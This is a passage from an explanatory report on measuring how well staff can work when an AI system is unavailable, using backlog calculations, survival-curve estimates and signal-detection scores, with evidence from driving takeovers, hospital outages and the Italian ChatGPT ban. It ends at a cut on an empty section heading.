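Observers should record what people do as well as what the system logs, because the two records can differ on the order of events. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) studied real-road recordings of drivers taking over from systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to brake or steer before the system switched off. The median gap was 0.08 seconds, but in an office it could be several minutes. If a clerk gives up on the AI at 9:05 and starts reading the claim herself, she has begun manual work 10 minutes before the switch to manual work is officially declared at 9:15.

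### Who decides that a result is correct

The checker needs a standard written before the drill, such as the benefit rules in force that day. It should settle whether a decision counts if the amount is right but the letter cites the wrong regulation, or if the award is a few pence out. If the office leaves these questions until the drill, a checker who knows that everyone is waiting for a first correct decision will be tempted to be generous. Mixing the manual decisions with ordinary ones, so that the checker can't tell them apart, removes most of that temptation.

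Some fields have no agreed standard for a correct result. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles on drivers taking over from automated cars and found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went, but no generally accepted criterion. Some researchers treat a wide margin to the car ahead as a sign of a good takeover, while others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. A benefits office has a clearer standard, since a claimant is either entitled to the money or not, but an office that uses AI to draft letters or summarise meetings will have to define a correct result for itself.

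One easy case can make this time misleadingly short. If a drill starts at 9:00 and a clerk correctly renews a claim at 9:20 for somebody whose circumstances haven't changed, the time to the first correct manual result is 20 minutes, even if nobody in the office can handle a self-employed applicant until the afternoon. To prevent this, the office can decide before the drill which type of claim counts, or report a separate time for each type. It can also give several clerks the same seeded case, a test claim with a known answer, and time each of them. The time to the tenth correct decision is a useful addition because luck affects it less. None of these replaces measuring accuracy over many cases, since an office can get one decision right and still have a high error rate.

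### Times from a hospital and a robot

Few published studies report times for people working without their usual systems, and those that do cover only part of the period from the failure to the first correct result.

*Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes how Severance Hospital in Seoul, which has 2,462 beds, switched off its information system for 90 minutes to replace servers. The hospital chose 2:00 a.m. on a Sunday in August 2023, when it expected the fewest operations and emergency patients. Beforehand, it announced the downtime, distributed guides, trained staff and held mock drills. During the downtime, staff could still read patient records on a backup server, and they sent orders through an app the hospital had built inside Microsoft Teams.

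During the 90 minutes, doctors issued 22 prescriptions through the app: 10 for medication, 9 for laboratory tests and 3 for other examinations. On average, the relevant department carried out a prescription 18 minutes and 40 seconds after a doctor issued it.

This figure covers the time from when the doctor issued each prescription to when the department had carried it out. It isn't a time to manual, because it leaves out any time staff spent noticing the loss, declaring an emergency or finding the app. Jo and colleagues don't report whether the orders were correct. They also don't say how long orders take on an ordinary night, so we can't tell how much the downtime slowed things down. Some of the 18 minutes must have gone on dispensing drugs and running tests, which take time whatever software the doctor uses. And the staff had swapped one computer system for another, so their experience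 is closer to switching to a backup AI model than to working without AI.

The stage times also show why each timestamp needs a clear definition. Nurses took 8 minutes and 3 seconds on average to confirm a prescription, and the next stage took 7 minutes and 17 seconds. The sum, 15 minutes and 20 seconds, is 3 minutes and 20 seconds less than the total. Jo and colleagues say in one place that the second stage ended when the department verified the order and in another that it ended when the department completed the order, which may explain the difference.

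An organisation can learn more about the stage of finding procedures from their follow-up survey. Of the 93 staff who replied, only 34 had ever written or carried out a prescription by hand. Eleven thought they could always do so, 74 said they would need to look at guidelines, and 8 said it wasn't possible. These are people's own estimates, and two-thirds of the users didn't answer. Still, a ward where most people need the guidelines will lose time if they can't find them.

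*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) measured a different part of the period, the time to take control. After a simulated failure of a bolt-tightening robot's powered driver, an operator had to turn the bolt with a hand controller whose movements the robot's arm copied. Across 20 trials, it took 3 to 10 seconds to go from stopping the robot to having effective control through the hand controller. The operator tightened the bolt correctly in 19 trials. In the other, the arm collided with itself and the operator didn't notice.

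One experienced operator did all 20 trials on the same day after training, so the range of 3 to 10 seconds shows what a well-prepared person can do. It is also little help in estimating how long the whole job takes. Pagliara and colleagues cite records from the Joint European Torus (JET), a nuclear fusion experiment, where operators ran bolts by remote control. The median time was 163 to 240 seconds per bolt, depending on the operator's experience, and individual delays lasted from 12 seconds to more than 10 minutes. The equipment was different, so the comparison is rough, but even the slowest takeover in the 20 trials took only about a sixteenth of the shortest median time per bolt at JET. Pagliara and colleagues therefore define the full time as the normal running time plus the time to detect a fault, step in, recover and check the work again.

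### Why takeover time is too short

Researchers have measured takeover time most often in cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Takeover time ran from an alert or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

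That range partly reflects how quickly the drivers had to act. In one of the fastest experiments, participants took 0.87 seconds to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign. In the slowest, they watched a 60-second countdown and took over after about 20 seconds. Within studies that compared a short and a long time allowance, drivers with the long one took 1.35 seconds more on average. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds, and drivers were one second faster the second time they took over.

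A lack of urgency may distort the times recorded in an office drill. Clerks who know that nothing is at stake may be slow to look for the rulebook, and the office would then mistake their lack of hurry for a lack of ability. Using real claims helps, as does telling staff to work as they would in a real outage.

All these times end very early in the driver's job. According to *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, one widely used criterion for a successful takeover is that the driver has turned the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues report that some researchers stop timing even earlier, when the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Like opening a claim, turning the wheel by 2 degrees only begins the task. Martens and Zhang (2020) note in *Transition from automated to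 manual driving* that their meta-analysis measured the time of takeovers and not their quality.

Studies that continue timing after drivers take back control report much longer times. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024, *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*) analysed two simulator experiments and found that drivers needed 8 to 10 seconds to settle into a steady speed and course. Their heart rate and skin response took longer to settle. In a simulator study with data from 37 drivers, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014, *Transition to manual*) found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. Drivers steered more steadily when the automation switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because they had looked away from the road.

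Gruden and colleagues also review three experiments by other researchers in which drivers said "stable" when they felt fully in command of the car. This took 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds on average. In another study they review, about a quarter of the drivers spent more than 10 seconds of every minute outside their lane, and this continued for more than five minutes after the takeover. These studies used different simulators and tasks, so their results can't be compared exactly. But the difference between under 3 seconds and over 5 minutes is far too large for the equipment to explain, and much of it comes from what each team required before it stopped timing.

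Recordings from real roads support this. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still catching up with the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They calculated the time to collision, meaning how long the car would take to hit that vehicle if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these events, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it, so the danger usually kept increasing after the driver had control.

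The drivers probably took over because the gap was closing, and a car needs time to slow down even when the driver brakes perfectly, so this finding doesn't show that they made things worse. It does show that having control is different from having dealt with the problem. Engineers who decide how much warning a car should give already allow for this difference. From the studies they reviewed, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a recommended allowance of another 6 seconds.

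The benefits office can't use these driving times to estimate its own, because a claim can wait while the clerk thinks and a driver who takes over already knows how to drive. The order of events carries over better, in that people first gain control and only later produce work that is good enough. A clerk could start on a claim after 30 minutes, the takeover time, but the first correct decision took twice as long. Reporting only the takeover time would leave out the stages in which missing skill is most likely to show.

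### Typical times and slow ones

Times like these usually have a long tail, because they can't fall below zero but some people take very long. A few slow results pull the average above the median, the time by which half the people have finished. Zhang and colleagues had only medians for ten of their studies, so they multiplied the medians by 1.123 to estimate the averages.

Individual times vary far more than group averages suggest. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton at the University of Southampton asked 26 people to take over from the automation in a driving simulator at 70 miles an hour, when there was no emergency (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *Over to You, Automation*, 2017). Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to Wang and Zhou. A car that allowed every driver only the average time would give the slowest drivers far too little time to take over safely.

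An organisation should report the median, so managers know what to expect on a typical day, and the slowest times, so they know whom a failure is most likely to hurt. If it has only five or ten results, it can list them all. Once it has agreed how long is too long, it can also count how often people were too late. Sherry and Bashatah propose this for pilots and other operators, using the share of runs that took longer than the time available. The time available also varies between runs, so comparing the average response time with the average time available would miss the runs in which a slow response coincided with a fast-moving emergency.

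### When the drill ends without a correct result

The slowest times often go unmeasured. If managers stop a drill before anyone reaches a correct decision, the only result is a time such as "more than 50 minutes", which statisticians call a censored result. The same happens in a real outage when the AI comes back before anybody has finished a case.

An average response time can easily leave out censored results, such as cases where the person never responded. Sherry and Bashatah describe 48 accidents with automated vehicles, 13 of which had no usable timing, in some cases because the operator never stepped in. An average of the other 35 would leave out those operators.

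Medical trials often end while some patients are still alive, so researchers draw a survival curve, which shows the share of patients still alive at each point in time. The same method suits drills, which can end before an office produces a correct result. For drills, the curve shows the share of offices that have not yet produced one. Suppose ten local offices each run a drill of up to two hours. Six reach a correct decision, managers stop two early, and two run the full two hours without reaching one.

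| Minutes since the AI went off | Offices still in the drill just before | What happens | Estimated share without a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | One succeeds | 90% |
| 35 | 9 | One succeeds | 80% |
| 40 | 8 | One succeeds | 70% |
| 50 | 7 | Managers stop one drill | 70% |
| 60 | 6 | One succeeds | 58% |
| 70 | 5 | One succeeds | 47% |
| 80 | 4 | Managers stop one drill | 47% |
| 95 | 3 | One succeeds | 31% |
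| 120 | 2 | Both drills end | 31% |

At each success, the method multiplies the share of offices still without a correct result by the fraction of remaining offices that did not succeed at that moment. After 40 minutes, the share is 70%. Managers then stop one drill at 50 minutes, which leaves six offices. One of the six succeeds at 60 minutes, so the share falls to five-sixths of 70%, or 58%. The office that stopped early counts for its 50 minutes and then drops out of the calculation. Statisticians call the result a Kaplan–Meier estimate.

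The estimated median is 70 minutes, the point where the curve falls below one half. Using only the six successful offices would give a median of 50 minutes, and counting the four unfinished drills as successes at the time they ended would give 65. Both methods also hide the most worrying finding, that about three offices in ten would still have no correct decision after two hours. The curve can't give an average time, because nobody knows how long those offices would have needed.

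Wang and Zhou used the same method because, in some of their recordings, the vehicle ahead went out of view before the danger had passed. They estimated that the gap stopped closing or the safety margin recovered a median of 2.1 seconds after the takeover, and within five seconds in about three-quarters of cases.

The method assumes that cases that drop out would have continued much like those that remain. Wang and Zhou caution that this may not hold for their data, since traffic conditions may affect when a recording loses the vehicle ahead. In AI-off drills the assumption is usually false, because the stop rule mostly ends drills in offices that are struggling, so the curve makes offices look faster than they are.

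The result for the ten offices depends on what would have happened at the two that stopped early. If both would have succeeded a minute after stopping, two of the ten offices (20%) would have had no correct decision after two hours. If neither would have succeeded within the two hours, four offices (40%) would have had none. The true share is between 20% and 40%, and probably nearer to 40%.

An office can also avoid some incomplete timings by letting the clerk finish her claim by hand after the stop rule ends the drill. Technicians restore the AI for the claimants, and a colleague deals with the real claim. The clerk is under less pressure by then, so the office should record that she finished after the stop. It will still know whether she needed another five minutes or couldn't do the claim at all.

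## How much work people can sustain without the AI

The first correct decision shows that someone in the benefits office can still do the work. How long claimants wait depends on how many correct decisions the clerks make each hour and whether they can keep up that pace.

The office calculates its sustainable manual capacity by dividing the number of correct results by the hours that staff took to produce them, and states the conditions. A complete figure would be "30 correct decisions an hour, held for four hours by 20 clerks and two checkers on normal shifts, with the usual mix of claims". The office should also report how many decisions failed the check. If the clerks issue 32 decisions an hour and two are wrong, their capacity is 30, because the wrong ones took up time without settling a claim. An office that skipped the check would report 32, and the two wrong decisions might be appealed.

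### Calculating the backlog

The backlog at the end of any period is the backlog at the start, plus new claims, minus claims completed correctly. Once the AI is back, the time needed to clear the backlog is its size divided by the office's spare capacity, which is the office's rate of work with AI minus the rate at which new claims arrive.

Suppose the benefits office holds an eight-hour drill and starts with no claims waiting. The start-up delay takes the first hour. The clerks then complete 40 claims an hour for three hours and 30 an hour for the last four.

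| Hour | Claims arriving | Correct decisions | Backlog at the end of the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| 5 | 60 | 30 | 150 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 180 |
| 7 | 60 | 30 | 210 |
| 8 | 60 | 30 | 240 |

Of the 480 claims that arrived during the drill, the clerks have completed 240 and 240 are waiting. With the AI back, the office can process 100 claims an hour, but 60 new ones arrive each hour. That leaves capacity for 40 claims an hour from the backlog, so clearing it takes six hours. Dividing 240 by the full rate of 100 gives a mistaken estimate of 2.4 hours, because it leaves out the 144 new claims that would arrive in that time.

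The sustained rate in this drill is 30 an hour, half of demand. If managers had stopped the drill after four hours, they would have seen three steady hours at 40 and reported that rate, two-thirds of demand. This peak rate is useful for planning a short outage, but an office that relied on it for a longer one would have too few staff.

The average over all eight hours is also 30, but only because the empty first hour happens to cancel out the three faster ones. Such an average combines a one-time delay with a continuing rate, so the office should publish the hourly figures.

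The sustained rate should come from the last part of the drill, after staff have had their breaks and at least one shift has handed over to the next. The incoming shift has to find out where each half-finished claim stands. Shortages can also take hours to show. If one of the two checkers goes home at lunchtime, decisions pile up on the other's desk however fast the clerks write them.

### Tired clerks or harder claims

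If output falls from 40 claims an hour to 30, the clerks may have run out of easy claims rather than become tired. Suppose a renewal takes 20 minutes by hand, a new claim takes an hour, and equal numbers of each arrive. The average claim then takes 40 minutes, and 20 clerks complete 30 an hour. Clerks under pressure may pick out the renewals. If three-quarters of the claims they complete are renewals, the average falls to 30 minutes and output rises to 40 an hour. When they go back to the normal mix, output returns to 30 an hour, even though they are working as fast as before.

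Choosing easy claims also makes the backlog harder to clear. In this example, 150 of the 240 claims left at the end are new, so clearing them may take longer than six hours even with the AI. The office can avoid being misled by recording completed and waiting claims by type. To look for fatigue, it can give clerks seeded cases of equal difficulty early and late in the day and compare times and error rates.

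A study of security analysts shows why the cases need to be equally difficult. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), 148 people investigated two computer security alerts in sequence, some by hand and some with an AI product from Dropzone AI. The researchers scored each investigation's completeness on seven steps it should have covered. From the first alert to the second, the score fell by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the AI group. The Alliance concludes that AI makes analysts more resistant to fatigue.

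The study has a commercial interest behind it. The Alliance promotes Dropzone's product in the same article, and participants were asked how likely they were to recommend it. The two alerts also differed. One concerned public access to files stored with Amazon and the other concerned failed logins to a Microsoft system, so the study can't show whether both groups did worse on the second alert because they were tired or because it was harder.

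The accuracy figures do not fit the fatigue explanation well either. Without AI, 68% of participants reached the right conclusion on the storage alert and 63% on the login alert, compared with 97% and 85% with AI. If the login alert came second, as the order of the results suggests, accuracy fell more in the AI group (12 percentage points) than in the manual group (5 points). The study gives some evidence that people did these two tasks faster and more accurately with the product. But two investigations are far too few to show how manual work holds up over a shift. To test for fatigue, the researchers would also have needed to give half the participants the alerts in the opposite order.

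### Overtime, borrowed staff and postponed work

An office can also raise its output by using more labour than it reports. In the example, each clerk completes 1.5 claims an hour, so five people from another department working at the same speed would raise output from 30 to 37.5 claims an hour. Overtime can produce the same figure. If the 20 clerks stay two hours late, they finish another 60 claims, for a total of 300 that day. Dividing 300 by the planned eight hours gives 37.5, but the clerks worked ten hours, so the rate is still 30.

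Postponed work is harder to see. Clerks who stop answering the telephone have more time for claims, but the callers ring again the next day. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found postponed work and other hidden effects when they asked ten frequent users of AI chatbots in South Korea to do without them for four working days. Some participants put tasks off until the study was over. Others accepted lower standards in their writing, and a private English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. Participants often underestimated how long a task would take without AI.

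Oh and colleagues used diaries and interviews and did not measure output. Six of their ten participants were students, who can often put off work more easily than clerks can. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due that week. An organisation that asks for volunteers may likewise miss people with such deadlines, along with the tasks they find hardest without AI.

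Managers need to record which of these methods people use in a drill, so that anyone planning for a longer outage can ask which will still be available on the fifth day. They don't need to forbid any of them, because all would be reasonable in a real outage.

| What raises output | What the office should record |
|---|---|
| Borrowed staff, including managers who help | Hours worked by each person, the work they left undone, and correct results per hour of labour |
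| Overtime and missed breaks | Actual working hours, with output divided by those hours |
| Postponed work | Each skipped task and the time needed to catch up |
| Easier cases | Completed and waiting cases by type |
| Lower standards | Results against the standard set before the drill |

The office can then report two rates, one with the extra help and one with normal staffing. The second will usually be the better guide to a long outage. If all the offices rent the same AI, they will lose it at the same time and none will have staff to lend.

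### Four days on paper in three Swedish emergency departments

The failure of a patient record system in Sweden shows how extra staff can hide the effects of an outage. In November 2017, hospitals in a county of 457,000 people took the system down for an update they expected to last 44 hours. The new version needed more server capacity than they had, and the system failed again soon afterwards. It was unavailable for 96 hours in all.

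Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms had already arranged to survey staff in the county's emergency departments before, during and after the update (*Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, 2019). Staff rated their workload from 1 to 6, and the researchers counted 4 or more as high. Each pair of figures in the table shows normal operation first, then the downtime.

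| | Linköping | Norrköping | Motala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median patients arriving per hour | 4, then 4 | 5, then 4 | 2, then 2 |
| Median length of stay | 3 h 56 min, then 4 h 15 min | 3 h 34 min, then 4 h 50 min | 2 h 47 min, then 2 h 51 min |
| Patients per bed | 0.42, then 0.48 | 0.71, then 1.59 | 0.45, then 0.47 |
| Ratings of high workload | 28.5%, then 38.4% | No data | 22.9%, then 41% |
| Extra staff | A doctor, a nurse and an enrolled nurse | A trainee doctor from 8:00 to 21:00 | A doctor from 8:00 to 21:00, only to assess arriving patients |
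| Means of tracking patients | A shared digital list | None | A whiteboard |

Patients arrived at about the usual rate, and the share admitted to hospital did not change significantly. But Linköping had added an entire team, and its patients still stayed 19 minutes longer. Output per member of staff must therefore have fallen, so patient numbers alone overstate how much capacity the departments kept. Nobody can calculate the size of the fall, because Wretborn and colleagues don't report how many people normally worked a shift.

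Norrköping fared worst, with patients per bed more than doubling, though the median stay rose by only about a third. Very long stays for some patients could explain the difference, since they raise crowding but hardly affect a median. Errors in the times staff wrote on paper and typed in later could also have contributed. Norrköping has no workload ratings because the department did not think it safe to use staff time to collect them. Drills that rely on busy staff to keep records may likewise lose data from the team under most strain, which is a reason to bring in outside observers.

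Wretborn and colleagues suspect that extra staff and simple tracking tools helped, but a comparison of three departments of different sizes can't prove it. Stays barely changed at Motala, but it was also the smallest department, and its staff could see most of it at a glance. The published figures combine all four days, so they don't show whether the last day went worse than the first. Staff had also known about the planned part of the downtime for more than a month.

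The departments lost their records rather than an AI, so the increases in length of stay do not apply to AI-off drills. But the hidden labour is still relevant, because a benefits office could also report normal output through an outage while its clerks worked much harder and its claimants waited longer.

### Patient numbers after ransomware attacks

Studies of ransomware cover many more hospitals and longer disruptions. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay identified 74 attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They used claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to count patients before and after each attack. They compared the attacked hospitals with others in the same state but outside the local area, because nearby hospitals might have received extra patients as a result of the attack.

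In the first week, patient numbers at the attacked hospitals fell by 17 to 25% across emergency, inpatient and outpatient care. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) later published the study in an economics journal. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), patient numbers fell by 17 to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

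A hospital that treats about 80% of its usual patients has not necessarily kept 80% of its capacity. Attacked hospitals often send ambulances elsewhere, so fewer patients arrive. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals absorbed most of the displaced patients. These patients do not appear in the attacked hospital's backlog, so it could seem to be coping even though other hospitals were treating patients it would normally have treated.

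Patients already in the hospital when the attack began also did worse. Their in-hospital death rate rose by 34 to 38%, according to the published abstract. A count of patients treated therefore overstates how much adequate care the hospital provided.

Hospitals also differed widely from these averages, and many attacks caused little or no disruption. In one of the worst cases that McGlave and colleagues cite from news reports, emergency nurses in Silverdale, Washington, had more patients than they could care for during a 2022 attack and called 911 for help.

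The recovery within three weeks is the closest this research comes to showing how manual work changes over a long outage, but it has at least two possible explanations. Staff may have become better at working on paper, or technicians may have restored the computers. Digital Health Insights reports that the average major downtime lasts more than four weeks, which would favour the first explanation, but the article gives no source for that figure. Until somebody separates the days staff worked on paper from the days they had working computers, the recovery isn't evidence that a benefits office would speed up in its third week without AI.

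### What happened to output when AI was unavailable

Most research on the loss of AI itself is about programmers, because many of them work on GitHub, a website that publicly records changes to shared code. This research began after Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. Access returned at the end of the month.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), completed within three weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban, compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. It measured output by whether a user released a finished version of a program on a given day, which happened on about 2.4% of days. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation,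 and broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that paper a year later. It covers more than 36,000 users over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Experienced developers showed no systematic change in overall output, but they resolved slightly fewer routine issues. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce any output in the first two working days without ChatGPT, and this effect then shrank. These results supersede the earlier finding of a fall of one half.

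*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) argued that four days is too short to study work that goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Productivity, measured by new projects, saved changes to code and proposals for changes, fell by 6.4%. The study found the loss mainly among less experienced developers, the group that had seemed to benefit in the four-day study.

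The two studies used different measures and comparison countries, so the length of the ban may not explain why they disagree. Neither measured work without any AI, because Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and could reach ChatGPT through software that hides their location. Many of the GitHub users may never have used ChatGPT, which had been public for only about four months, so the loss among people who relied on it could have been much larger than 6.4%. The figures are more than three years old, and today's AI tools do much more of a programmer's work.

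Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of 5,868 service failures at 30 AI and computing providers since January 2025. He then looked at people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both new programs and their trades. He estimated how an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI changed the number of these people who released a new trading program each day.

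| Day | People releasing a new program, compared with normal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 67% | 49 to 92% |
| One day later | 82% | 57 to 117% |
| Two days later | 66% | 51 to 86% |
| Three days later | 123% | 90 to 169% |

Wu suggests that programs awaiting a final test miss their release on the day of the outage, while those at an earlier stage miss theirs two days later. Over the first three days, the shortfall is about 85% of one normal day's releases. Extra releases on the fourth day recover roughly a quarter of that. The net loss is about 15% of normal releases over the four days, with a confidence interval from almost nothing to about 31%.

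Measuring only the day of the outage would have shown a loss of a third and missed the second dip and the start of the catch-up. The catch-up is uncertain because the interval for the last day is consistent with no change. Programs already in use kept trading normally, and the same people's releases of other kinds of program did not fall significantly. Wu counts releases but doesn't know how much work each required, which of these people used AI, or whether they switched to another supplier.

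If people can switch to another model, losing access to one may not affect their output at all. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who had used Claude Fable 5, which a US government directive made unavailable for 19 days in June 2026. During the suspension, the share of their proposed code changes that named Fable 5 fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, and about three-quarters named Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The developers proposed 4.8 changes a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after access returned.

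These developers still had AI, so their steady output doesn't show how much they could do without it. The study's measure of correct work was also weak. Hua counted changes that somebody accepted into a project within seven days, but in a sample of about 2,000, the developers had accepted 95% of the changes themselves. A benefits office would have the same problem if its clerks approved their own decisions.

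One result suggests that skills gained with an AI can survive an outage. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average. According to Wu, the same research showed that agents who had used the assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. They may have learned good answers from its suggestions. A clerk could also learn by reading the AI's drafts closely, but has less chance to if they approve the drafts without reading them.

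### Whether a short drill predicts a long outage

A drill of a few hours is long enough for the most common outages. Wu's register contains 709 disruptions that lasted between one and 24 hours and affected developers using models from 17 AI companies. These disruptions lasted about 3.6 hours on average, and many were probably partial. The average excludes shorter and longer failures, such as the 19-day suspension.

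An office preparing for a week without AI has to extrapolate from the drill, and its forecast depends on why output fell. Suppose the AI stays off for five eight-hour days and claims keep arriving at the same rate. A manager who had seen only the first four hours of the drill would expect the clerks to continue at 40 an hour and predict a backlog of 840 claims by the end of the week. If the clerks slowed because they were tired, and they recover each night, they will do 40 an hour each morning and 30 each afternoon, and the backlog will reach 1,040. If they slowed because they had run out of easy claims, they will stay at 30 an hour after the first morning, and the backlog will reach 1,200. Clearing these backlogs with AI would take 21, 26 and 30 hours respectively.

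A short drill can also underestimate how much work people can sustain. Clerks who have never written a decision may get much faster by Thursday, and managers can simplify forms or hire former staff. But borrowed staff have to go back to their own work, postponed tasks come due, and the monthly payment run may fall in the second week. The studies of Italy and of ransomware don't show which of these effects is stronger, so the office shouldn't assume that they cancel out.

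An office can learn more by combining two kinds of drill. A full drill of one day, with at least one change of shift, shows how the whole office performs. Two or three clerks could also work without AI for two weeks while their colleagues continue to use it. If those clerks complete 10% more in the second week than on their first full day, the office has some reason to raise its estimate of how much work it could do in a long outage. If they slow down, the office should lower that estimate. As in any partial drill, the results would show how individual clerks change, but not how a whole office under strain would.

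## Error rates and the loss of unaided skill

Clerks who lose their AI can always speed up by checking less. The benefits office tried to prevent this by counting only correct decisions, but that count is misleading when most claims have the same answer. Suppose 57 of the 60 claims arriving each hour are eligible. A clerk who approved all 60 without reading them would make 57 correct decisions an hour, almost twice the 30 that the whole office sustained by doing the work properly. That clerk would be right 95% of the time but would approve every ineligible claim.

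A clerk who refused every claim would catch all the ineligible ones but also turn away everyone in need. The office therefore has to measure both the hit rate, which is the share of ineligible claims that clerks catch, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of valid claims that they wrongly refuse. Neither rate covers valid claims that clerks approve for the wrong amount, so the office should record those mistakes separately, with the sums involved.

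### Testing people with seeded cases

To calculate these rates, the office needs claims whose right answers it already knows. Ordinary work supplies too few of them. An eight-hour drill would include about 24 ineligible claims, and nobody would know about any that both the clerk and the checker missed.

Seeded cases solve this problem. The office takes a verified claim, plants a known fault in it, such as a payslip that contradicts the declared income, and puts it in the queue. It also adds verified claims with no fault, to measure false alarms. It pays out no money on any of these claims. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends this method for testing whether people can find errors when an automated checker is unavailable, and compares it to the way software testers plant faults in programs.

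The cases have to be new to the people taking the test. Somebody independent has to settle the right answers, because two judges who rely on the same outdated guidance will agree and both be wrong. The planted faults should also be the kinds the office most needs to catch, because the score applies only to those. For example, a clerk who spots every false payslip may still miss a forged tenancy agreement.

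The choice of cases also depends on why the AI might fail. If a supplier's servers go down, clerks will face the usual mix of claims. If the AI fails because it can't handle a new type of claim, clerks will face the claims they know least about, and a test on last year's cases will overstate how well they would do.

Clerks are likely to be more suspicious in a test where half the claims are ineligible than in a normal week, when only 1 in 20 is. Spreading the seeded cases over several weeks of partial drills would reduce this effect but delay the result.

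### Separating skill from caution

Suppose one team catches 50% of ineligible claims and wrongly refuses 5% of valid ones, while another catches 78.9% and wrongly refuses 20%. The second team may catch more only because it is more willing to refuse claims.

Gan and Gan separate the two with a standard measure from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory assumes that each claim gives a clerk some impression of how suspicious it is. Valid claims vary around a low level of suspicion and ineligible ones around a higher level, and each group forms a bell curve. The clerk refuses any claim above a threshold. A more cautious clerk sets a lower threshold, but this doesn't move the curves. The sensitivity index, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

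d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a given percentage of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0, and 5% lies below −1.645, so z(5%) is −1.645. For the first team, d' is therefore 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|
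| 50% | 5% | 1.645 |
| 78.9% | 20% | 1.645 |
| 91.1% | 5% | 2.993 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 |

The first two teams are equally good at telling valid claims from ineligible ones and differ only in caution. The third row, from Gan and Gan's example, shows the first team with a working automated checker. In the last row, people refuse valid and ineligible claims equally often, so they can't tell the two apart at all.

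Squaring d' shows how much the checker adds. If the people and the checker draw on independent evidence, their squared values add. The team's squared d' is 2.71 alone (1.645 squared) and 8.96 with the checker, so the checker contributes 6.25. The office can also test the checker by itself on the same claims. If its squared d' is well above 6.25, either it mostly repeats what the clerks already know, or the clerks aren't making full use of it, perhaps because they defer to it instead of combining its evidence with their own. The comparison works best when the checker gives a graded score rather than just a pass or fail.

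A test needs a large number of cases to estimate d' precisely. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, Gan and Gan put the standard error of the first team's d' at about 0.25, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.1. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the team would catch a third of ineligible claims at the low end of that range and two-thirds at the high end. Raising the number of clean cases to 400 cuts the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases when false alarms are rare.

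At the office's manual rate of 30 claims an hour, 200 seeded claims would occupy all 20 clerks for 6 hours and 40 minutes. Each clerk would get five faulty and five clean claims, enough for a rough score for the office but too few to tell much about any one clerk.

The formula also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. The office can check this by asking clerks how confident they are in each decision and calculating the rates at several levels of confidence. If the assumption fails, the office should use a version of the index that allows for unequal widths. d' measures only how well people detect faults, not how well they write letters or calculate awards.

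### How a better AI can leave weaker staff

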